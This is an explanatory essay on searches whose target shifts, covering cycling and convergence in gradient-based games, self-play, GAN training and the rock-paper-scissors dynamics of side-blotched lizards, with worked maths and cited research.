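# Optimisation with a shifting target: cycling and convergence in evolution and self-play

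## What it means for a search to have no fixed target

Ordinary optimisation is a search for whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. An engineer who wants the lightest bridge for a given load can compare any two designs and say which is better, and that ranking won't change. Some searches lack such a measure. In natural selection, the value of a trait can depend on which traits neighbouring organisms carry. In self-play, where a program learns a game against current or past copies of itself, the value of a move depends on how the copy would respond. Each improvement then changes what counts as a further improvement. Such a process may settle, cycle indefinitely, or spiral outwards.

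Stephen Fowler, a master's student in physics, argued on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, that evolution is not "conservative" in the physicist's sense and so can loop, as the throat colours of one lizard species appear to do. The argument appears in *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a draft in the thread *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the self-play training of the board-game program AlphaZero has the same feature and still produced very impressive play. The exchange took place after 11 April 2023, the date of a post that Fowler cites, Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023).

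### Fields with and without a height map

A search can be represented as a point on a map, with an arrow at every place showing which way the search moves from there. Together, the arrows form a vector field. The field is conservative if there is a function h that gives each place one height, such that every arrow is the slope of h, pointing straight uphill and longer where the ground is steeper. (For minimising a loss, the sign is reversed and the search moves downhill.) Game theorists usually call h a potential function. A point that follows the arrows of a conservative field can never return to a place it has left. Its height rises at a rate equal to the square of the arrow's length, which is positive wherever there is an arrow, so a point that returned would have to be higher than it was before at the same place, but h gives each place only one height.

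Fowler illustrates each case with an analogy. In one, a ball on a mountain range rolls into a hollow and stops because there is a great deal of friction. Without friction it would roll back and forth indefinitely, even though the landscape is conservative. In the other, a ball floats on the Lazy River, a theme-park ride in which underwater fans drive water round a level loop. The current pushes the ball forward at every point. If that push came from a downhill slope, the loop would have to descend all the way round and still return to its starting height, as in Escher's impossible waterfall.

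The field (−y, x) is a mathematical version of the Lazy River. Its arrow is (0, 1) at the point (1, 0), (−1, 0) at (0, 1), and so on anticlockwise round the origin. No height map has these arrows as its slopes. We can show this by adding up how much the arrows help a walker who goes once anticlockwise round the unit circle, a total physicists call the work. At angle t the walker is at (cos t, sin t) and heading in the direction (−sin t, cos t). The arrow there is also (−sin t, cos t), so the help per unit of distance is sin²t + cos²t = 1, and the total over the whole circle is 2π. If the arrows were slopes, that total would equal the difference in height between the end of the walk and its start, which must be 0 because they are the same point.

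A quicker test needs no walking. It uses the matrix of partial derivatives, or Jacobian, which records how each component of the arrow changes as each coordinate changes. If the arrows are slopes of some h, the y-derivative of the first component and the x-derivative of the second are both the mixed second derivative of h, so they must be equal. The same goes for every such pair in higher dimensions, so the matrix must be symmetric. For (−y, x) the two entries are −1 and 1, so no such h exists. If the matrix is symmetric everywhere and the region has no holes, a height map must exist. The condition on holes matters for Fowler's own example, because a ring-shaped river has a hole in the middle. Dividing the arrows of (−y, x) by x² + y² makes the matrix symmetric at every point of the water, yet the work round the loop is still 2π.

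A search without a height map can still converge. An example is the field (−x − y, x − y). The off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are again −1 and 1, so it is non-conservative. But a point that follows it turns round the origin at a steady rate while its distance from the origin decays like e⁻ᵗ, so each full turn brings it about 535 times closer. The field is the sum of a straight pull inwards, (−x, −y), which has a height map, and the rotation (−y, x), which has none. The squared distance to the origin falls all the way along the path even though its slope does not generate the arrows, so a process can lack a potential function and still have a quantity that steadily improves.

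*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) applies the same split to games in which several players each adjust their own parameters to lower their own loss. Together, the players' gradients form one field over the joint state, which in general need not be the gradient of a single function. The field's Jacobian always divides into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, which produces rotation. If only the symmetric part is present, the game is a potential game. Gradient descent can also converge in games that have no potential. The inward spiral above is one such game, with losses x²/2 + xy for the player who controls x and y²/2 − xy for the player who controls y, and gradient descent converges there if the steps are small. The paper's description of potential games as "exactly the games where gradient descent does converge" is therefore too strong if taken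 literally.

Rotation slows the process even when it converges. A computer moves the point in finite steps, each equal to the arrow times some step size. With the inward pull alone, any step size below 2 brings the point to the origin. Adding a rotation ten times as strong as the pull lowers that limit to 2/101, about a hundredth as large, because a longer straight step overshoots the tight curve and lands farther from the origin. Letcher and colleagues list this among the main problems with gradient methods in games, since rotational forces can require steps so small that convergence is too slow to be useful.

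A search can fail to converge even when it follows a fixed height map. In a valley of height x², the downhill arrow is −2x, and a step of size s takes the point from x to (1 − 2s)x. With s = 0.1, the point approaches the bottom. With s = 1, it jumps back and forth between 1 and −1, and with s = 1.1, each jump lands further up the opposite slope than the last. The landscape is conservative in all three cases, so the failures are due to the step size alone. Cycling in the record of a training run is therefore not enough to show that the target moved.

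### What moves the target

Let s(v, w) be how well a candidate v does when the state of things is w. The target is fixed if the candidates keep the same order under every w, and it shifts if some pair swaps places when w changes. The direction of improvement can vary with the state even when the target is fixed, just as the way up an ordinary mountain depends on where the climber stands. If the target does shift, it matters what changes w.

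Sometimes the surroundings change by themselves, as when a climate cools and thick fur becomes an advantage. Jon Garcia, a commenter in Fowler's thread, describes a counterpart in machine learning, a neural network whose training data drift while it learns, and adds that badly shuffled examples could even send the training in circles. In these cases the target would keep moving even if the population or the network stopped changing.

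In other cases, what is favoured depends on the searcher's own state. Garcia mentions the Great Oxygenation Event, when living things changed the fitness landscape on which they were evolving. Fowler gives a contrived but clear example of a language model that learns from human raters whose taste depends on what they have just read. They want lighter prose after reading dense scientific jargon, and something more formal after reading light prose. If the model is frozen, their preference stops changing once they have read its latest output.

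The target can also shift because an opponent is learning. In a generative adversarial network, a neural network called the generator produces images or other data, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Another commenter in the thread describes how the pair can get stuck in a cycle. The generator finds a single output that fools the discriminator, the discriminator memorises it, the generator switches to another, and in time the first one works again. If the discriminator were frozen, the generator would have a fixed target.

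Self-play partly resembles both the tiring raters and the adversarial pair, since there is one learner and its opponent is a copy of itself. The cases that follow all involve a searcher that moves its own target or an opponent that learns. Drifting surroundings cause practical problems in both biology and machine learning, but a cycle caused by outside changes raises no puzzle about the search itself.

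### Who beats whom

Most of the exact results concern zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A player's policy is its complete rule for choosing moves, which may involve chance. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against a given opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, the best response to "always rock" is "always paper", the best response to "always paper" is "always scissors", and the best response to "always scissors" is "always rock". A learner that repeatedly switches to the best response against its own latest policy will cycle through these three policies indefinitely, even though each new policy beats the one before it.

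A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. Against such an opponent, every move wins, draws and loses equally often, so every policy scores 0 on average and neither player gains by switching. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) say in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that, loosely speaking, the equilibrium replaces the idea of a best agent in games that have none.

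Whether there is a best agent depends on the pattern of wins and losses among agents. A relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. It is cyclic if this can fail. Balduzzi and colleagues use stricter definitions that involve the margins of victory. They call a game transitive if every agent can be given a rating such that the margin between any two agents is the difference between their ratings. The Elo system in chess uses a similar idea, in which the rating difference determines the probability of winning. They call a game cyclic if each agent's margins average to zero over all possible opponents, so that its wins are offset by losses. They prove that every symmetric, zero-sum game between agents with adjustable parameters is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

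Suppose that A beats B by 3 points, B beats C by 3, and A and C draw. Take each agent's average margin, counting a draw with itself, as its rating: 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The ratings predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. The real margins are the sum of these predictions and a remainder in which A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 2, as in rock-paper-scissors. This cycle is strong, but it isn't visible in the actual results because A and C draw.

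Self-play relies on the transitive part. Balduzzi and colleagues write that it assumes local improvement is global improvement, meaning that a new version that beats the previous one also beats all the earlier ones. This is true in a transitive game. If one player adjusts v to raise f(v) − f(w) while the other adjusts w to raise f(w) − f(v), their joint update follows the slope of f(v) + f(w), so both players climb the same height map.

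Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate the cyclic extreme with what they call the disc game. An agent is a point on a disc, and agent v scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against agent w. Three agents spaced at equal angles beat one another in a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. In self-play, an agent moves in the direction that most steeply increases its score against its present copy, which is (v₂, −v₁). This is the rotating field from before, with the arrows reversed. With very small steps, the agent travels round a circle. Each version beats the one just before it, but an agent more than halfway round loses to the version it started from, and after a full lap it becomes that version again.

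Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, and a limited set of agents may not reveal whether the transitive or the cyclic part dominates. Someone who had seen only rock and paper played would conclude that paper is stronger and have no reason to suspect a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that looks beaten may belong to a cycle nobody has fully seen yet.

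### Four meanings of "it converged"

When the score is fixed, one can easily follow progress by plotting it. Letcher and colleagues note that this no longer works when each player has its own loss, as in a generative adversarial network, where neither side's loss is a useful guide to the quality of the images. People who report that such a process "converged" may therefore mean rather different things.

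Convergence can mean that the last iterate (the current state of the process) settles, or that the time average (the average of all the states so far) does. A point that circles the origin never comes to rest, but its average position approaches the origin. Letcher and colleagues cite theorems showing that, for gradient descent and a wider family of learning rules, the time average approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would have done better with one fixed choice throughout, which is a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. The last iterate may still keep moving.

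A third claim is that the newest version scores better than older ones did against a fixed panel of opponents. This is the most natural thing to measure, but the result depends on which opponents are in the panel. The fourth is that exploitability falls to zero. The exploitability of a policy is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it, beyond the game's equilibrium value. In rock-paper-scissors that value is 0. "Always rock" has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because "always paper" wins half the rounds against it and loses a quarter. Exploitability is 0 only when the player chooses each move a third of the time.

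The four can differ even in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors. In the table, three learners play this game, and the fixed panel is one opponent who always plays rock.

| Learner | Last iterate | Time average | Score against "always rock" | Exploitability of the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes round rock, paper, scissors | Never settles | Settles at equal thirds | Repeats 0, 1, −1 | Stays at 1 |
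| Stops at "always paper" | Settles | Settles at "always paper" | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches equal thirds and stays | Settles | Settles at equal thirds | 0 | 0 |

The learner that always plays paper has stopped changing its strategy and wins every game against the panel, but it loses every game to an opponent who plays scissors. If it switched to choosing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, its exploitability would fall from 1 to 0, but so would its score against the panel. The same change can be an improvement in one sense and a decline in another, so a claim of convergence means little unless the reader knows which sense is meant.

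All four apply to each of the cases that follow, from lizards to language models. Exploitability is the hardest to establish. Its rough counterpart in biology is whether a rare type could enter the population and spread. In a game as large as Go, nobody can compute a true best response, but researchers can train an attacker and measure how much it wins. This shows that a policy is at least that exploitable. If the attack fails, a better attacker might still succeed.

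## Two learners that each follow their own gradient

The smallest game in which two gradient learners chase each other has one number per player. The first player controls x and tries to minimise the product xy, while the second controls y and tries to maximise it. The game is zero-sum, and its only Nash equilibrium is (0, 0). If either number is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other number is, so neither player can gain by moving alone from (0, 0).

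A gradient learner changes its own number in the direction that improves its result fastest, treating the other player's number as fixed. The slope of xy in x is y, so the first player, who is minimising xy, moves x at a rate of −y. The slope in y is x, so the second player, who is maximising xy, moves y at a rate of x. The joint arrow is therefore (−y, x), the rotating field of the Lazy River. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at a rate of 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so in continuous time the pair circles (0, 0) for ever at a constant distance. If the pair starts at (1, 0), the second player raises y because x is positive, and the first player lowers x once y is positive. When x reaches 0, y is at its largest, so x keeps falling. The second player then lowers y because x is negative, and the pair continues round the circle.

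A computer takes finite steps, and each straight step overshoots the curve, so the pair spirals away from the origin. If both players move at the same moment with step size s, the point (x, y) goes to (x − sy, y + sx). The new squared distance from the origin is (x − sy)² + (y + sx)², which equals (1 + s²)(x² + y²) because the cross terms cancel. With s = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005. The first two steps from (1, 0) lead to (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). After 100 steps, the pair has gone round about 1.6 times and its distance is 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times its starting value.

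Smaller steps only slow the outward spiral. A thousand steps of size 0.01 cover the same time and end at about 1.05 times the starting distance. Taking turns helps more, with the second player responding to the x that the first has just chosen. The quantity x² + y² − sxy then stays exactly constant, and for s = 0.1 the pair moves around an ellipse between 0.976 and 1.026 from the origin. It no longer spirals outwards, but it still doesn't approach the equilibrium.

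### Looking one step ahead

In the extragradient method, each player first computes an ordinary gradient step without taking it. Both players then move from their current position, using the gradients at the point those trial steps would have reached. From (1, 0) with s = 0.1, the trial steps lead to (1, 0.1). Using the gradients there, the first player lowers x by 0.01 and the second raises y by 0.1, so they end at (0.99, 0.1), slightly inside the circle.

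In general, the point moves to ((1 − s²)x − sy, (1 − s²)y + sx), which is the ordinary step plus a small inward shift of −s²(x, y). Each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 − s²)² + s², which is 0.9901 for s = 0.1. After 100 steps the distance is 0.9901⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 times the original, and it takes 926 steps to fall to 1% of the original. The best step size for this game is about 0.71, which reduces the 926 steps to 33. The method no longer converges at step sizes of 1 or more.

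Looking ahead requires a second gradient computation at every step. Optimistic gradient descent avoids this by extrapolating from the previous gradient, moving along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. In the xy game with s = 0.1, it also ends at about 0.61 times the starting distance after 100 steps. Daskalakis and Panageas, in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, credit earlier work with showing that the method's last iterate converges in unconstrained games whose objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one. The xy game is a borderline case, since xy is linear in each variable.

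### Pull and rotation

Both methods work by adding an inward pull to a field that only rotates. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) derived such a pull for games in general in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, the conference paper that Letcher and colleagues later extended. The players move along −ξ, where ξ is the vector of their gradients. The Jacobian of ξ, J, has a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (J − Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. In the xy game, ξ = (y, −x) and J has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so S is zero and J is purely rotational.

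Balduzzi and colleagues call a game Hamiltonian if S is zero everywhere, after the formalism physicists use to describe systems that conserve energy. The conserved quantity is H = ½|ξ|², half the squared length of the joint gradient. Its gradient is Jᵀξ, which equals Aᵀξ in a Hamiltonian game. As the players move along −ξ, H changes at a rate of −ξᵀAᵀξ. This rate is a single number, so transposing it leaves it unchanged. But transposing also replaces Aᵀ with A, which equals −Aᵀ, so the rate equals its own negative and must be 0. In the xy game, H is half the squared distance from the origin, so the pair stays on its circle.

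Moving down the slope of H would lead straight to the equilibrium of the xy game, but it would be a poor rule for games in general because H is also 0 where every player is at the worst point for its own loss. Symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA) keeps the players' own gradients and adds only a correction for rotation, replacing ξ with ξ + λAᵀξ for some weight λ. In a potential game, A is zero, so the correction vanishes. In the xy game, the correction adds an inward pull of λ(x, y), and if λ equals the step size, the result is exactly the extragradient step. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of √0.82 per step and is about 0.00005 of its original value after 100 steps.

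The correction is also useful when a game already has some inward pull. Balduzzi and colleagues tried the losses x²/2 + 10xy and y²/2 − 10xy, which give a rotation ten times as strong as the pull. Ordinary gradient descent converges on this game only with steps below 2/101, or about 0.02. In their tests it converged very slowly at a step size of 0.01, diverged slowly at 0.032 and diverged rapidly at 0.1. SGA converged faster at 0.01, still converged at 0.032 and began to overshoot only at 0.1. For a step size of 0.032, one can calculate that gradient descent multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1.02 per step, while SGA with an illustrative weight of λ = 0.1 multiplies it by 0.71.

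They also compared SGA with optimistic mirror descent, a relative of the optimistic method above, on a game of the xy type. The optimistic method was faster at its best, but SGA converged over a wider range of learning rates. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the optimistic method as diverging at learning rates outside the range from 0.3 to 1.2. At the low end it may only have been slow, because they stopped each run after 250 steps. In the xy game, optimistic steps of size 0.1 do converge, but after 250 of them the pair is still at 0.28 of its starting distance.

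A fixed positive λ can pull players into an unstable point. Balduzzi and colleagues construct a game in which the origin weakly repels the players while a strong rotation carries them round it. Each player could lower its own loss by leaving the origin, but SGA with λ above a small threshold pulls both of them in. To prevent this, they choose the sign of λ by checking whether |ξ| is growing or shrinking as the players move, so that the correction strengthens attraction near stable points and repulsion near unstable ones. They concede that an adjusted player may raise its own loss, but accept this because their aim is to find a stable point, for instance a network that produces good samples, and the players' losses are only a means to it.

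Two players with exactly opposed interests can follow their gradients without cycling, as a zero-sum game from Balduzzi and colleagues shows. The first player controls x and has the loss x² + y², while the second controls y and has the loss −(x² + y²). This game has the potential function x² − y². The first player moves x towards 0, the second moves y away from 0, and neither player's gradient depends on the other's number. The players never cycle, but they converge only if y starts at exactly 0, because otherwise y moves away from 0 without limit. The players in the xy game also have opposed interests, but they cycle because each player's position determines which way the other should move, and the two dependencies have opposite signs.

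Splitting the matrix into S and A at each point doesn't split the game itself into two simpler games. Zhou, Dong and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Decomposition of Differential Game* that a game's gradient field can't in general be written as the sum of a potential game's field and a Hamiltonian game's field, because the Hamiltonian class is very small. If the derivative matrix of a smooth field is antisymmetric everywhere, it must be constant, so the field is a fixed rotation plus a constant shift. In most games the rotation varies from place to place. Zhou and colleagues offer a looser division in which the second component has zero divergence, so its flow neither compresses nor expands volume. Gradient descent in that component may return near its starting point repeatedly or drift off to infinity.

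### Averages that settle while play does not

In the xy game, the two learners circle the equilibrium, but their average positions over time converge to it. Since x changes at a rate of −y, the average of y over a time T equals the total drop in x divided by T. On a circle of radius 1, x can change by at most 2, so the average of y is at most 2/T in size and goes to 0 as T grows. The average of x goes to 0 by the same argument.

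With finite steps of constant size, the outward spiral can also keep the average position from converging to the origin. After 100 simultaneous steps of 0.1 from (1, 0), the average is about 0.26 from the origin and the pair is 1.64 away. After 1,000 steps, the average is about 1.4 away and the pair is about 145 away.

The general result concerns no-regret learners, whose regret goes to 0 (or below) whatever the opponent does. A player's regret is the average payoff of the single strategy that would have served it best in hindsight, minus the average payoff it actually received. Suppose two such learners play a zero-sum game with a finite number of moves, each has regret of at most ε, and the first player's average payoff is v. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than v + ε against the second player's average strategy. No fixed strategy of the second player would have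 held the first player's average strategy below v − ε. So the most the first player can earn against the second's average strategy exceeds the least it can earn with its own average strategy by at most 2ε. This difference is the sum of the two average strategies' exploitabilities, so both go to 0 as the regret does.

The proof does not restrict what the players do from one moment to the next. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) found that actual play does not also settle for a broad family of learners called "follow the regularized leader". At each moment, such a player chooses the mixed strategy with the highest total payoff so far, minus a penalty that discourages it from putting all its weight on one move. In continuous time, the player's regret is at most a constant divided by the elapsed time, which is a very strong guarantee.

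In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins a point if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of showing heads. With one common penalty, the learning rule becomes the replicator equation from biology, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population's mean fitness. Here the types are heads and tails, and p changes at a rate of 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1) while q changes at a rate of −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1). The product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) stays constant under these rates. Its largest value is 1/16, at the equilibrium where both players choose heads half the time. Play that starts anywhere else with both probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 keeps a lower value, so it never reaches the equilibrium and instead follows a closed loop.

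Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a version of this for every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, one that gives each move some probability. Almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property known as Poincaré recurrence. The proof tracks the players' accumulated payoff differences, whose flow preserves volume and is confined to a bounded region by a constant of motion, like the product above. A small ball of starting states therefore keeps its volume as it moves, and since infinitely many separate copies of it can't fit in a bounded region, some must eventually overlap. If a game has no interior equilibrium, the players drop the moves that no equilibrium uses and then keep shifting among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomising.

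As in the xy game, finite steps push play outwards. The discrete counterpart of the replicator equation is the multiplicative weights update. A player keeps a weight for each move, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's payoff, and chooses moves in proportion to their weights. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that when the equilibrium is interior, play moves away from it and towards the boundary, where some moves have probability zero. This holds for different and even decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, likewise found that play moves to the boundary at any constant step size, although some researchers had expected the discrete rule to behave like the continuous one. In matching pennies, a player near the boundary shows the same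 side almost every time, so its exploitability is close to 1 even when its average strategy is close to half and half. Bailey and Piliouras object to the usual description of such learners as "converging to equilibrium".

Daskalakis and Panageas proved that the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights converges in constrained problems of this kind too, so the players need not use their averages.

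Averaging is harder to use as a remedy when the players are neural networks. The no-regret proof relies on the fact that playing two strategies half the time each earns the mean of their payoffs. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally produce a network that earns that mean. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. Averaging those weights gives a = b = 0, and the resulting network returns 0 for every input. Storing many past networks and picking one at random each time does average their behaviour, but it means keeping and running all of them. The guarantee also needs low regret, which gradient descent on a network's non-convex loss doesn't ensure. As Letcher and colleagues point out, a game between such networks may not even have a Nash equilibrium.

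### Generative adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a practical example of this game. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator gives each sample a score to distinguish real samples from generated ones. If both networks are powerful enough, the equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the true data distribution and a discriminator that outputs 0 everywhere on it, because real and generated samples are then indistinguishable.

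Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced this to two numbers, θ and ψ. In their "Dirac-GAN", every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score ψx. High scores mark fakes in their notation. Apart from a constant, the shared objective is f(ψθ) with f(t) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. So θ changes at the rate −f′(ψθ)ψ and ψ at the rate f′(ψθ)θ. This is the xy game again, with θ for x and ψ for y, except that both rates are multiplied by f′(ψθ). That factor changes only the speed of motion, not its direction, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the pair circles the equilibrium.

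Suppose the generator outputs θ = 1 and the discriminator is flat. The discriminator learns an upward slope, since 1 is fake and 0 is real. This slope pushes θ down towards 0, but it keeps steepening while θ is positive and is steepest when θ reaches 0. The slope then pushes θ past 0, even though the generator's output is perfect there. The discriminator doesn't flatten at that point because its slope has no effect on the objective when θ = 0.

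When both networks update simultaneously, the pair spirals outwards from every starting point, at any learning rate. Since f′(0) = ½, a learning rate of 0.2 means that the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 per step when the pair is close to it. Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles when the networks took turns. Updating the discriminator several times for each generator update didn't make the pair converge. Neither did switching to the Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant with a different objective, with a fixed number of discriminator updates.

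A gradient penalty does fix this. It penalises the discriminator for being steep. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², so ψ now changes at a rate of f′(ψθ)θ − γψ, and the squared distance from the equilibrium, θ² + ψ², falls at a rate of 2γψ². Before the pair reaches equilibrium, this distance stops falling only for an instant whenever the discriminator is flat (ψ = 0), so in continuous time the pair converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

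The eigenvalues of the derivative matrix at the equilibrium, −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼), show how fast the pair converges. For γ = 0.6 they are −0.3 ± 0.4i. The first part is the rate of shrinking and the second is the rate of turning, so each full turn brings the pair about 110 times closer to the equilibrium. At γ = 1 the imaginary part vanishes and the pair stops spiralling. Above that, one of the two rates of shrinking becomes slow again, and at γ = 5 it is only about 0.05. Mescheder and colleagues write that at the critical value the field has no rotational component left and behaves like an ordinary optimisation problem. That is true of the paths, but the field remains non-conservative at every γ because the off-diagonal entries of the matrix are still −½ and ½. The penalty therefore makes training converge without giving the two networks a common height map.

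For real GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proved the weaker result that training with the penalty converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, the learning rates are small enough, the generator can produce the true distribution, and some regularity conditions hold. The proof covers data that lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs, as photographs probably do among all combinations of pixels. This case matters because a discriminator can be steep in directions that lead off the surface, where there are no real data to correct it, as in the Dirac-GAN. In their image experiments, unpenalised training quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output, while training with the penalty was stable. The Dirac-GAN is an imperfect guide to practice, however, because WGAN-GP, which pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1 instead of 0, fails to converge on it, but practitioners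 have used WGAN-GP successfully on images.

The evidence that generators rotate through their outputs is weaker than the theory. Balduzzi and colleagues trained small GANs on points from 16 clusters in a four-by-four grid. With ordinary simultaneous training, the generator first concentrated on a few clusters (mode collapse) and later moved from cluster to cluster (mode hopping). They liken this to the cycles of the xy game, but they don't show the later iterations. With SGA, the generator converged to all 16 clusters. This is consistent with the idea that rotation caused the problem, but they used only one artificial two-dimensional data set and chose the learning rates by looking at the results.

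Mode collapse alone doesn't show that the networks are cycling. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, attribute it to undesirable local equilibria, in which case the networks would be stuck rather than cycling. A generator can also fail without hopping between clusters. Letcher and colleagues trained a GAN on a single round cluster of points in 75 dimensions, and it captured the spread of the data in only one direction. Training with SGA approximately recovered the spread in all 75.

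### What later GANs claim about convergence

These results date from 2017 to 2019, when GANs were among the leading methods for generating images. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) returned to the problem after diffusion models had drawn much of the field's attention. Its model, R3GAN, changes GAN training in two ways. First, the discriminator's loss depends on the difference between the scores of a real sample and a generated one, so the generator can't succeed by moving all its samples just across a single dividing line. Second, training penalises steep slopes in the discriminator's output at both real samples (the R₁ penalty) and generated ones (R₂).

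Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the new loss does not always converge without penalties, but converges locally with either penalty. As with the Dirac-GAN, they prove convergence by showing that all the eigenvalues at the equilibrium have negative real parts. By this theorem, R₁ alone should be enough near the equilibrium. But when they tested R₁ alone on StackedMNIST, an image set with 1,000 equally common kinds of picture, training diverged early, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. With both penalties, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds, whereas the classic GAN loss with both penalties was equally stable but produced only 693.

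Their explanation is that a network at the start of training is far from the equilibrium, so a local guarantee doesn't apply to it. A powerful discriminator that is penalised for steepness only at real samples can still become extremely steep at generated ones, and in the failed runs it did. They observed that R3GAN was stable from a random start, but they proved stability only near the equilibrium.

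The remaining evidence for R3GAN is the quality of its samples. On FFHQ, a set of face photographs, it scored 2.75 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, an established GAN. This distance compares statistics of real and generated images, and lower is better. Because the measure is fixed, it can show that the images improved, but it can't show that the two networks have converged or that a newly trained discriminator would fail to tell the images from photographs. Huang and colleagues had also not yet tested the model on higher-resolution versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on large-scale generation from text.

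Some of these qualifications are missing from later work that uses the method. *Beyond Data Scarcity* (2025), which uses R3GAN to generate embryo images from a small data set, says the loss "prevents mode collapse" and leads to better convergence. The StackedMNIST result supports the claim about mode collapse for one benchmark, and convergence has been proved only near the equilibrium.

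## Side-blotched lizards and the rock-paper-scissors cycle

The lizard in Fowler's example is the side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*), a small species of western North America. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour has its own mating strategy. As The New York Times (2026) reported, orange males fight for large territories and guard up to six females. Blue males guard one or two females on a small territory and help one another against orange males. Yellow males hold no territory and mate secretly with females that other males are guarding. Orange beats blue because orange males regularly take females from blue males. Blue beats yellow because blue males usually chase yellow males off. Yellow beats orange because orange males have too many females to watch, so yellow males can slip past them.

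According to UC Santa Cruz, Sewall Wright predicted rock-paper-scissors games in 1968 and John Maynard Smith did so in 1982, but nobody found one in nature until the biologist Barry Sinervo described the side-blotched lizards in 1996.

### Six years on a sandstone outcrop

Sinervo and his colleague Curtis Lively published the finding in *Nature*. The study has become a standard teaching example, and *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) begins with it and reproduces its main data. From 1990 to 1995, Sinervo and Lively followed the lizards on a 250-metre outcrop in Merced County, California. They marked the adults individually and mapped their home ranges from daily censuses, covering 62 to 127 males a year from 1991 on. They measured a male's success as the number of females living on his range alone, plus a share of each female whose range also overlapped other males'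 ranges.

Blue males were common in 1991, orange males in 1992, yellow males in 1993 and 1994, and blue males again in 1995. The correlations between males' neighbours and their access to females fitted this order. In 1992, for each orange neighbour, blue males had sole access to 0.11 fewer females on average, while yellow males had sole access to 0.23 more and shared access to another 0.54. Blue males had shared access to 0.25 more females for each yellow neighbour. These correlations don't rule out the possibility that some territories attracted both the neighbours and the females. But when Sinervo and Lively put payoffs estimated from the field into a model, the mix of colours in the model oscillated too.

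The data contain one complete cycle, from blue to blue in four years. (*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* gives the period as about six years, which seems to be the length of the study instead.) One cycle can't show whether the next would be as large. In a mathematical model of the game, that depends on how much a winner gains compared with how much a loser loses.

### Three regimes of one equation

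The replicator equation, which described the players' mixed strategies in matching pennies, also describes how the mix of types in a population changes. Let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Individuals meet at random, and each gains w for a win, loses l for a defeat and gets 0 for a draw. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its fitness is wz − ly. The fitness of paper is wx − lz and that of scissors is wy − lx. Weighting each by its share gives the mean fitness

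m = (w − l)(xy + yz + zx).

Rock's share then changes at a rate of x(wz − ly − m), and the other two shares follow the same pattern. With w = l = 1 and rock, paper and scissors at shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, paper's share grows at a rate of 0.09 because rock, which it beats, is common. Rock's share shrinks at a rate of 0.05 and scissors' at 0.04.

The product xyz shows whether the population is heading for the equal mixture or away from it. It has its largest value, 1/27, when every share is one third, and it is 0 when any type is missing. The logarithm of x changes at a rate equal to rock's fitness minus m, and likewise for the others. The three fitnesses add up to (w − l)(x + y + z), which is w − l because the shares add up to 1. The logarithm of xyz therefore changes at a rate of

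(w − l) − 3m = (w − l)(1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)).

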